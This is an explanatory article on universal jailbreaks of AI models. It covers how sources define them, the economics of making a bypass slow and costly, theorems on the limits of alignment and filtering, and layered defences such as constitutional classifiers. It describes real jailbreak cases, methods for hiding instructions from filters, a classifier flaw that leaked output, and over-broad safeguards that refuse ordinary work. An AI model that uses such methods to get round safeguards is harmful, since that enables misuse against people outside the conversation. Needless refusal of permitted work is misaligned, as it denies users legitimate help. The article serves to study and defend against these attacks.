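# Universal jailbreaks and the aim of making them too slow and costly to use at scale

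## What a universal jailbreak is

A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests, such as requests about chemical weapons or about breaking into computer networks. Most jailbreaks unlock only one answer, or one kind of answer, and fail on the next request. Since 2025, several developers and outside testers have described the strength of a model's safeguards by reporting whether anyone found a universal jailbreak and how many hours the search took. These results depend on what counts as "universal", which has no agreed definition. Thresholds differ enough that the same technique can count as universal in one test but not in another.

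### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous amount of text, including plenty of chemistry, biology and computer security. Without further training, the model would try to answer a question about a poison much as it would one about a cough medicine. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. For research, they also keep versions that never went through this stage. These helpful-only models answer whatever they can, and testers compare jailbroken answers with their fully detailed ones to judge how much a jailbreak has extracted.

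Refusal training sometimes fails, so developers add other measures, and all of these together are called safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described the safeguards for its model GPT-5.5, starting with refusal training. Automated monitors block risky answers during a conversation, and staff can suspend an account that keeps asking for them. Security professionals who prove their identity can get fuller access separately. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, relies heavily on classifiers, which are separate automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful.

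Drawing the line is hard because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it is useful to both attackers and defenders. A company might ask a model to search its own code for security holes as routine maintenance, and a criminal with a stolen copy of that code could type the same request. In July 2026, Anthropic explained how it sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it had released the month before. Writing ransomware is a prohibited use. Developing an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a flaw, is high-risk dual use, and Anthropic wants the classifiers to block it even though professionals do it every day with a client's permission. Finding flaws that other tools already find is low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign. In the middle of this range, whether a request is legitimate often depends on who is asking and with whose authority, which is seldom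 clear from the text of the request.

Classifiers also sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin by setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A blocked harmless request is called a false positive, and users experience it as a refusal to help with ordinary work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch and expected the extra refusals to annoy people.

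### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Sources differ on which safeguards a jailbreak must get past. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the word for any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, including filters and monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers that model's testing and risks, uses it for adversarial prompts that get around refusal training. The card's jailbreak scores come from the model without its full set of production safeguards, so a classifier in the public product may still stop a prompt that succeeds in that evaluation.

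The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes safety evaluation from jailbreak evaluation. Safety evaluation measures whether a system produces harmful output in response to ordinary or openly harmful requests, while jailbreak evaluation measures whether its safeguards hold when someone is trying to defeat them. Two systems with similar safety scores can differ widely in how easy they are to jailbreak.

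In June 2026 Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three cases by what they unlock. For example, suppose a school runs a homework assistant that must never reveal the answers to next week's physics exam, which has forty questions. As a precaution, the school also blocks all discussion of last year's exam, even though the library has a copy.

In a minor jailbreak, a pupil finds a way of asking that gets the assistant to work through a question from last year, an answer the school blocked only out of caution. The equivalent for Fable 5 is a technique that unlocks only requests within the safety margin, such as getting the model to point out a software flaw that weaker models also find. Anthropic, assessing its own product, judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June 2026 was minor, including the one that led to the model's suspension earlier that month. It allows that a minor jailbreak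 may sometimes also work on requests whose harmfulness is ambiguous.

A narrow harmful jailbreak is like a method that gets a pupil the answer to one question on an upcoming exam but fails on the next. Information the school wanted to protect has leaked, but only one piece of it. Anthropic regards most narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do little with them.

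A universal jailbreak lets a user get answers to almost any question the model would normally refuse. The user doesn't need to find a new trick for each question, and it makes little difference which answers the developer thought would be hardest to extract. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, Anthropic said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak of the model eventually. On 30 June, it wrote that nobody had found one yet.

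In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used "universal" in an earlier sense, to describe a single string of text that worked on many prompts and often on many models.

### How many answers make a jailbreak universal

Anthropic's three categories have no numerical thresholds, and people can disagree about what counts as "a wide range of harmful behaviours". Anyone who runs a test, or pays a reward for a successful attack, needs a clear threshold for success.

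*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, gives the most careful definition of a universal jailbreak. The paper defines it as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. Such an approach in effect turns the model into a version with no safeguards. The paper's test was stricter than its definition about how many queries had to be answered. It required answers to all ten target queries on a fixed list, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives.

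Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested later versions of the same defences with eight target queries. A full success again required answers to all eight. They added a lower grade, the high-risk vulnerability, for attacks that got answers to more than five. In a footnote, they restated the 2025 definition, but as success on "a majority" of target queries, a much weaker condition than either the original wording or their own test.

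FAR.AI set its threshold lower and its list longer. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested jailbreaks against 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A technique that succeeds on three quarters of the requests in a domain, which is 54 of the 72, counts as universal for that domain. (In one passage the threshold is "at least" 75 per cent and in another "greater than", so a technique with exactly 54 successes sits on the line.)

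*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, defines universal jailbreaks as techniques that override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories". In 2026 the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that the technique drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, but did not say how many queries there were. The institute's general definition is looser than this result, so a technique that missed one of the queries might still have counted as universal.

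The table applies each rule to a hypothetical technique that gets fully detailed answers to seven out of eight queries, assuming the same success rate on longer lists of queries.

| Source of the rule | Share of queries required | What one success requires | Verdict on seven out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | All ten | At least half the detail of an unrestricted model | Not universal |
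| Cunningham and colleagues | All eight | At least half the detail of a model without safeguards | Not universal, but a high-risk vulnerability |
| Timm and colleagues | Three quarters of 72 | Passing scores from three automated graders | Universal, with about 63 successes against a mark of 54 |
| UK AI Security Institute, as OpenAI reported its test | Every query supplied | Content that breaks OpenAI's policy | Not universal, if every query must succeed |

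The technique fails three of the four rules and comfortably passes the fourth. It fails both Anthropic tests, although it appears to meet the written definitions behind them. Seven out of eight is a majority, and most people would call 87.5 per cent a vast majority.

The number of queries a jailbreak must work on to count as universal also affects published results. When Cunningham and colleagues tested an older set of classifiers, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, each of which worked on at least six of the eight queries. Only four worked on all eight, so the system had four universal jailbreaks under the strict rule and 13 under the footnote's majority wording.

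A rule that requires an answer to every query also gets harder to satisfy as the number of queries grows. Suppose a technique works on 90 per cent of requests in a domain, and each success is independent of the others. On a single run, it has a 43 per cent chance of getting answers to all eight of eight queries, and a 35 per cent chance of getting answers to all ten of ten. With FAR.AI's 72 requests, it would almost certainly meet the three-quarters threshold. Real testers adjust a technique and try again, so these are not the odds in an actual test, but they show that "all ten" is a harder standard than "all eight". OpenAI's phrase "all malicious cyber queries" cannot be compared with these standards without the number of queries.

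Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on how good each answer must be. No participant in the 2025 test got the model to answer all ten queries with half the detail of an unrestricted model. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, nobody got beyond six. FAR.AI's graders check that a response complies with the request, is relevant to it and contains at least half of a list of harmful elements, but Timm and colleagues did not check whether the content was correct. The AI Security Institute similarly warns that the compliance it measures may be a poor guide to risk, because a model can comply with information that is inaccurate or that a novice could not use.

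"Universal" nearly always means universal within a domain, so a universal jailbreak for cyber requests may be useless for chemistry requests. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak if it passes in any one of their five domains, and most of those their random search found worked in only one.

A model can therefore have quite serious leaks even if testers found no universal jailbreak, especially when the rule requires a jailbreak to get answers to every question. Participants in the 2025 test did extract some harmful information. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak is more informative if it also gives the number of questions, the detail required and the best partial score.

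### Why breadth matters

The concern with breadth rests on the claim that serious harm usually takes many steps. Somebody who wants to make a chemical weapon has to acquire materials, process them and deal with whatever goes wrong along the way, and help with one stage is little use to someone stuck on the next. Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with people without expert training. Novices cannot check scientific claims themselves, so they need a source that is reliably right. They also need it to answer most of the questions that come up, and to give specific instructions where an expert would need only a general explanation. A universal jailbreak gives them all of this at once.

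OpenAI gives a similar reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity. According to its account of GPT-5.6, meaningful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, in which the model acts, checks the result and tries again. For biological and chemical threats, the company says it is less worried about one response slipping past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting and would keep running into refusals and account bans.

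In a hypothetical project, an attacker needs 30 answers from a model whose safeguards would block every one. Finding a narrow jailbreak for each answer, at two hours apiece, would take 60 hours. A universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find would cover all 30 in less than an eighth of the time. Narrow jailbreaks would be faster if the attacker needed three answers or fewer (six hours for three, against seven). From the fourth answer onwards the universal jailbreak is faster, and each further answer adds two hours to the time it saves. A second project of the same size in the same domain would take another 60 hours with narrow jailbreaks but no search time with the universal one, provided that the developer has not fixed the vulnerability in the meantime.

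The same sums help judge the competing pass marks. A seven-hour technique that works on seven eighths of requests would get about 26 of the 30 answers. Four narrow jailbreaks for the rest would add eight hours, for a total of 15. A technique that only just clears FAR.AI's three-quarters mark would leave about eight answers to get, for a total of 23 hours. Both totals are far closer to seven than to 60, which is a fair argument for counting such techniques as universal. The argument for the strict rule is that the missing answers may not be random. If safeguards hold best on the few most dangerous steps, the attacker may find no narrow jailbreak for those steps, however long they try, and so be unable to finish the project with the 26 answers they have.

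OpenAI says that the attacker's effort grows exponentially when each turn needs its own jailbreak. In the example it grows linearly, two hours at a time. It would grow exponentially if each search could fail and a single failure ended the project. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, the chance of getting through all 30 is about 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent it drops to about 4 per cent. How closely real attacks fit this depends on whether an attacker can retry a failed step another way. Often that will be possible, so linear growth is the safer assumption for anyone who wants to avoid overrating a defence.

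Breadth is also a less reliable guide to a jailbreak's severity when a single answer can do great damage. Anthropic's July 2026 draft of a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds a new, critical and hard-to-discover flaw in widely used software. Even if the technique were narrow and seldom worked, Anthropic would reserve the right to raise its rating, because one such flaw could expose a very large number of machines.

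## Why developers aim to raise the cost of a bypass

In its launch post for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic called it "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". Its goal was to make any that remain "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before people use them at scale. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks of any kind. The company had a similar aim in May 2025, when it described its ASL-3 standards, a set of protections for its more dangerous models, as making models "harder to use for catastrophic harm".

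A company that sells a model benefits when people expect less of its safeguards, so its claim that perfect safeguards are unattainable is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence comes from the practical difficulties any developer would face and from two sets of mathematical results.

### Why nobody can promise zero bypasses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. A computer checking a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27 by now. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but developers cannot ignore them, because the universal string that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 also looked like gibberish. Engineers can sometimes avoid an exhaustive search by proving mathematically that a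 small program behaves as intended. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, or a definition of "harmful answer" precise enough to use in one.

Testers can therefore only sample, so finding no jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Before the launch of Fable 5, participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on its classifiers without producing a universal jailbreak. If testers found such jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate of one every 500 hours, they would still have a 14 per cent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. At one every 334 hours, the chance would be 5 per cent. Other attackers may also have skills that the first group lacked. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that treating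 red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

Harmful and legitimate requests overlap in biology as they do in cybersecurity. One of Anthropic's examples comes from gene therapy, which uses adeno-associated viruses to deliver treatments. In a test on unpublished candidates, Anthropic's most capable models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A classifier that relies only on the words of a request can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker who types the same words, so it must either allow both requests or block both.

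A developer could refuse both every time, but the refusals add up quickly. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. If its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, it stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If catching the last harmful request requires tightening the classifier until it blocks a fifth of harmless traffic, the model will refuse about 190,000 more harmless requests a day.

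Anthropic accepted a milder version of this trade for Fable 5. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and said it had chosen to release early with overly broad safeguards. According to its early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch, although a working biologist would have encountered it far more often than the average user. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic later loosened them. Its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to the biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives".

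*FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for safeguards against misuse that threatens national security, describes the ideal safeguard as one that keeps dangerous knowledge from adversarial users without making the model less useful. A developer could easily meet either goal alone, by having the model refuse every request or by giving it no safeguards.

Physical security has the same difficulty. ARI, a US policy group, cites Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers parked thousands of miles inside the country. Ukraine hid the drones in freight trucks, which Russia has to let through because it depends on them for supplies. Searching every truck thoroughly might have stopped the attack, but it would also have delayed the country's freight.

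Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, do not rely on deleting dangerous knowledge from their models, although a jailbreak cannot extract what a model does not know. The Forum's report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains that the biological data that lets a model help with vaccines could also help someone modify a pathogen, and that removing all such material would make the model much worse at medical and security work. Models can also combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something dangerous, and a user can supply missing knowledge in the conversation.

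### What the formal results prove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two parts, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before anyone types a prompt, the bad part has a weight α, which may be tiny but is not zero. Behaviour gets a score between −1 and +1. The theorem assumes that the bad part's average score never rises above some negative limit, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two parts write differently enough for each further sentence to help tell them apart, by at least β on average. Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the score of the whole model down to within a small margin ε of the bad part's limit. The length of that prompt, in sentences, is

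(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Only the logarithm of α appears in the formula, so making a behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt needed very little. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20 for behaviours such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration in Meta's LLaMA models. With ε set at 0.1, the formula gives prompts of about one to seven sentences, and making the bad part ten times rarer would add less than half a sentence.

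Some common precautions make the attacker write a longer prompt, but under slightly stronger assumptions none of them removes the problem. If the developer puts a fixed instruction before every conversation, the length of a prompt guaranteed to work grows roughly in proportion to the length of that instruction. If the system generates several answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of its later input and steer it back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

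The theorem covers a frozen model prompted directly, without outside classifiers or staff who suspend accounts. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. The theorem also concerns a general tendency, such as being disagreeable, rather than success on a list of target queries. It would not apply to a behaviour with a weight of exactly zero, but nobody knows how to confirm that a large model contains none of a behaviour.

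The theorem's most important limit on the question of cost is that it proves a short prompt exists, but not that an outsider can find it with little effort. A safe that opens with a six-digit code can still keep out a thief who doesn't know the code. Wolf and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 2, an open model they could copy and retrain, but someone attacking a commercial model can usually only send prompts and read the responses.

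Since training alone leaves this gap, developers put filters around the model. The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns filters that read prompts and run much faster than the model they guard. A filter as powerful as the model would need about as much computing and would itself have to be checked. The theorem assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, cryptographic puzzles that are quick to set but take a known amount of computing time to solve. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts hide an instruction inside a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the faster filter does not.

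They prove a similar result for filters that read answers. Even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot distinguish some harmful answers from harmless ones, provided that it cannot break the cryptography. The result applies where harm is hard to judge, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. It matters less for a request such as step-by-step help with a known poison, where a specialist can recognise a harmful answer.

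Both theorems prove that a troublesome model exists, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. But they cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a kind of flaw that had once seemed just as artificial. This example is a good reason to take the theorems seriously. They rule out a filtering method guaranteed to work for every model, but they don't establish how well a particular filter protects a particular product, such as Claude or GPT. Ball and colleagues also conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, which the theorems don't establish for the models now in use.

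Neither paper proves that every commercial model has a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's "probably" is about as strong a word as the evidence supports. But a developer has no way to show that its model has none.

### The average cost of a harmful project

Computer security has long managed without such promises. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on Microsoft's tests of its own AI systems. They describe the practical goal of security as making a successful attack cost more than the attacker gains from it, ideally much more. For jailbreaks, a simple model of the average cost of one harmful project is

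D/n + u.

In an invented example, a jailbreak costs attackers $10,000 to discover, and each project that uses it costs another $200 to run, including any accounts lost to suspension. If the developer closes the jailbreak after one project, that project costs $10,200. If attackers complete two projects first, the average cost is $5,200, and if they complete 100, it is $300, most of which is running cost.

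The table adds two possible improvements to the safeguards. One makes the search ten times more expensive, and the other makes each project five times more expensive to run.

| Projects before the jailbreak is closed | D = $10,000, u = $200 | D = $100,000, u = $200 | D = $10,000, u = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,200 | $100,200 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $5,200 | $50,200 | $6,000 |
| 10 | $1,200 | $10,200 | $2,000 |
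| 100 | $300 | $1,200 | $1,100 |

A high discovery cost gives little protection if the jailbreak stays open, because attackers can spread that cost over many projects. If safeguards cost $100,000 to defeat, the average cost per project falls to $1,200 after 100 projects. Safeguards that cost $10,000 to defeat give the same average if the developer closes the jailbreak after ten projects. Attackers pay the running cost, u, on every project. With the $10,000 safeguards, raising u to $1,000 adds little to the cost of a single project but more than triples the average over 100.

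The model also has a break-even point for an attacker who wants money. If each project earns $1,000 and costs $200 to run, the attacker makes $800 per project and needs 13 projects to recover the original $10,000 and make a profit. If a developer reliably closes jailbreaks before the thirteenth project, the attacker loses money on the search. Attackers have to decide whether to search without knowing how long a jailbreak will last, so a record of quick repairs may deter them even when the next repair turns out to be slow.

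Sharing a technique lowers the cost of each project, because anyone can copy a prompt in seconds. Suppose the finder sells the technique to 50 people at $500 each, and every buyer completes two projects. The finder takes in $25,000, of which $15,000 is profit. Each buyer pays an average of $450 a project, compared with $5,200 a project for someone who searched alone and completed two. Buyers also don't need the finder's skill. If the finder posts the technique online for free, everyone else pays only the running cost, however difficult the original search was.

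Wide use also gives the developer more chances to notice the jailbreak. If each project has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it and getting it closed, attackers complete 100 projects on average. At 5 per cent they complete 20, and at 20 per cent they complete five. Over many such jailbreaks, with D and u as before, the average cost of a project rises from $300 to $700 and then to $2,200, even though the search is no harder. Anthropic now requires all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar capability to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests. A developer that kept no record of traffic would find it much harder to reduce n.

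Anthropic's stated goal includes "slow" as well as "costly" because time matters separately from money. If the search for a jailbreak takes six months and the developer updates its classifiers every two months, the technique may stop working before the attacker has finished developing it. A rich attacker can hire more people, but some of the work has to be done in sequence.

### Attackers whom a higher cost may not stop

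The cost model works best for harms that consist of many moderate incidents, such as fraud or ransomware. In biology, a single completed project might kill a great many people. Closing the jailbreak afterwards would not help the victims, and $10,200 would be very little to spend on an attack of that scale.

A developer can reply that a single project has to bear all the time and expense of finding a jailbreak, and that it usually needs many answers over a long period, during which the developer may notice. The attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which a jailbreak does not supply. These barriers reduce the number of serious attempts but do not make each attempt less dangerous. Suppose that 50 people a year would try, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is 39 per cent. If making a bypass slower and more expensive cuts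 the number to five, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, which is still far too high for an event of this kind. Where one success could be catastrophic, developers therefore have reason to accept more false positives and to restrict who gets access. Anthropic's broad blocking of biology requests is easier to justify on these grounds than similar blocking would be for credit-card fraud.

Governments are harder to deter because they can afford an expensive jailbreak. An intelligence agency that wants one will not give up over $100,000, and probably not over $10 million. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that every system remains vulnerable to an adversary with enough resources. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers choose safeguards based partly on the capabilities of the attackers they expect and the risk they are willing to accept. A developer's claims are therefore easier to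 judge if it names the attackers its safeguards are meant to stop.

Making a jailbreak slower and more expensive mostly delays a state. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime. It can be very useful in cybersecurity, because later attackers cannot use flaws that defenders have already repaired. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software, long before it offered comparable capabilities to the public. A state may also gain less from the jailbreak than a novice would, since it already employs experts and may have capable models of its own.

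Automation also threatens the cost model, by reducing D for everyone. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing tool, which can use models without safeguards to attack a target model automatically. They wrote in January 2025 that most models were cheap to jailbreak, which explained why real attackers seldom used expensive methods. In 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported that one of its authors had attacked four frontier models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up. The search found dozens or even hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them. If automation cut the discovery cost in the example from $10,000 to $100, even a single project would cost only $300.

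Developers can run the same tools before release. In one internal evaluation, Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 turns at short offensive cyber tasks and let it restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier generally available models, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks. A developer can also make hundreds of blocked attempts on its own system without having its accounts suspended, while an attacker has to make them under monitoring. But the developer has to find every serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one. The AI Frontiers result was also mixed, since the same cheap methods broke two of the models and found no universal jailbreak in the other two. Estimates of the cost of finding a jailbreak will need revising as search tools improve.

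An attacker may also avoid the strong safeguards by using a different model. If a weaker model and some extra work can do the same job for $1,000, no sensible attacker will pay more than $1,000 to jailbreak the stronger one. Raising the cost of the bypass from $1,200 to $12,000 would then not affect the attacker's choice.

In the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested less capable models, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 belongs to a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. People who run such a model on their own computers have no account to lose and no company monitoring their requests.

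Expensive safeguards are therefore worth most where the protected model can do something that the alternatives cannot. Anthropic's July 2026 policy for Fable 5 follows this reasoning and is meant to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. As other models improve, a safeguard that protects a rare capability this year may protect a common one next year. No single company can prevent that, but Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that regulation could help by requiring strict security practices across the industry and attaching legal consequences to attacks.

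Making a bypass slower and more expensive probably deters people with a passing interest most reliably, because they may give up after a few refusals or a suspended account. It can also deter criminals who work for money, as long as the bypass costs more than it earns and no cheaper model will do. Anthropic expects these criminals to try hard because cyberattacks can pay so well, and AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. A lack of profit will not deter a small group intent on mass killing, but the group may lack the money or skill to succeed. A well-funded state will nearly always be delayed rather than stopped.

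### Where the comparison with computer security fails

Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injections, attacks that slip malicious instructions into the text a model reads, will largely be brought under control, as buffer overflows were. Buffer overflows are memory errors that let attackers into a great deal of software in the early 2000s. Engineers never eliminated them, but layers of defence and safer design now largely contain them. The comparison supports the aim of raising the cost of a bypass, but it makes repairs look easier than they are.

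An engineer can usually find the code behind a software flaw, change it and check that the attack no longer works. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt gets past a model's safeguards, testers may not know why it worked, how often it will work again or which other prompts would do the same. People can also disagree about how serious the result is. Anthropic likewise says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also wrongly flags more requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Software patches sometimes cause problems too, but they do not usually block legitimate users.

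Ordinary systems also have a better way of deciding who may do what. A bank's computer checks a password and a list of permissions before it moves money, so it does not have to infer the customer's intentions from the wording of the request. A model open to the public often has little besides that wording to rely on. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum noted that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders when they set cyber safeguards, because many cyber capabilities are dual use. Identity checks make a model's situation more like the bank's, but they cannot show what a verified user intends.

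A company that runs its model on its own servers has an easier job in one respect than the maker of an operating system, because it can update a classifier for all users at once. When an operating system maker publishes a patch, customers may take months to install it, and attackers go on using the flaw against those who haven't. The AI company therefore has unusually good control over n in the cost model. It loses that control completely if it publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

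The two fields also differ in who bears the loss. A company protecting its own customer database can weigh the price of better security against what a theft would cost it. When someone misuses an AI model, most of the damage may fall on people who have never used the model and had no say in its safeguards, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on making attacks more expensive.

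## How safeguards make a bypass slower and more expensive

A request to a commercial model passes several checks before the user sees an answer, and the developer may keep checking after the conversation ends. Each check makes it slower or more expensive for an attacker to find a technique, use it, or keep it working once the developer starts looking for it. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes. The layers work well together only if the holes seldom line up, and a few published figures give some idea of how often they do.

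### The account

A developer can vet users before it screens their requests. OpenAI runs two vetting programmes for its GPT-5.6 models, one for security professionals and one for life-science organisations. Members get answers to some dual-use requests that the default settings block, but OpenAI still monitors members and refuses the most dangerous kinds of help. Individuals in the cyber programme must switch on extra account security to keep access to the most capable models.

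Vetting mainly makes a jailbreak harder to use. An attacker who wants the looser settings has to get or steal a verified identity, and may lose it during the first project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the more capable model that followed GPT-5.6, lists compromised trusted identities among the threats the company plans for. Because professionals can get the looser settings through vetting, the developer can also set stricter defaults for everyone else.

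### The check on the request

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, use one classifier to check the model's inputs and another to check its outputs. Both start from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what users may and may not get. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry, and the restricted topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted topics are important for limiting false positives, because a classifier that learned only from forbidden examples might flag any mention of a chemical.

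The researchers then turn the rules into training examples. A helpful-only model writes requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also give a helpful-only model descriptions of known techniques and have it invent new attacks. Finally, they add a pool of harmless requests so that the classifiers train on plenty of ordinary traffic.

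The input classifier is a language model trained on this material to judge the whole prompt. It also blocks prompts that try to disguise the coming answer from the second classifier. This mostly raises the discovery cost, because the attacker has to find wording that hides a request's purpose from the classifier but keeps it clear to the model. The written rules help with the third cost because, if attackers find a weak spot, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain without first collecting real cases of misuse.

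### The model's own refusal

A request that passes the input check reaches the model, which may refuse it. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. It also tests the refusals on difficult biology prompts with no monitors running.

| Share of biology prompts handled correctly by the model alone | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
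|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use: safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: no needless refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, needless refusals fell from 8.3 to 1.1 per cent, while unsafe responses to the severe prompts rose from 4.2 to 5.7 per cent. This looks like the familiar trade-off between the two kinds of error. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so better training can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once.

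OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a larger change in cybersecurity. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI suspended an account after its tenth refusal, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently at these rates, an attacker would get an average of about seven answers from each account on GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than one on Astra. A project that needed 30 answers would use up about four accounts on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on Astra. A real attacker would soon drop the prompts that fail and reuse the ones that work, which would narrow the gap. Even so, refusals that seem only to make a jailbreak harder to find can also make it more expensive to use if the developer counts them.

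### The check on the answer

If the model answers, the second constitutional classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. If the threshold were 0.6 and the estimates after four successive phrases were 0.03, 0.10, 0.38 and 0.71, the system would cut the answer off at the fourth phrase.

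Each training answer has a single label y, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 if it is not. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

λ × L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), with the sum running over k = 1 to T.

Here p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens, and L_BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. Every opening stretch of a harmful answer therefore counts as harmful, so the classifier does best by recognising early whether an answer will turn out to be harmful. L_NTP is a penalty for predicting the next token badly, weighted by λ. It discourages the classifier from fitting its training examples too narrowly.

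A classifier's flag helps only if the rest of the software then stops the answer. During human testing of an early version, a flaw in that software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this flaw.

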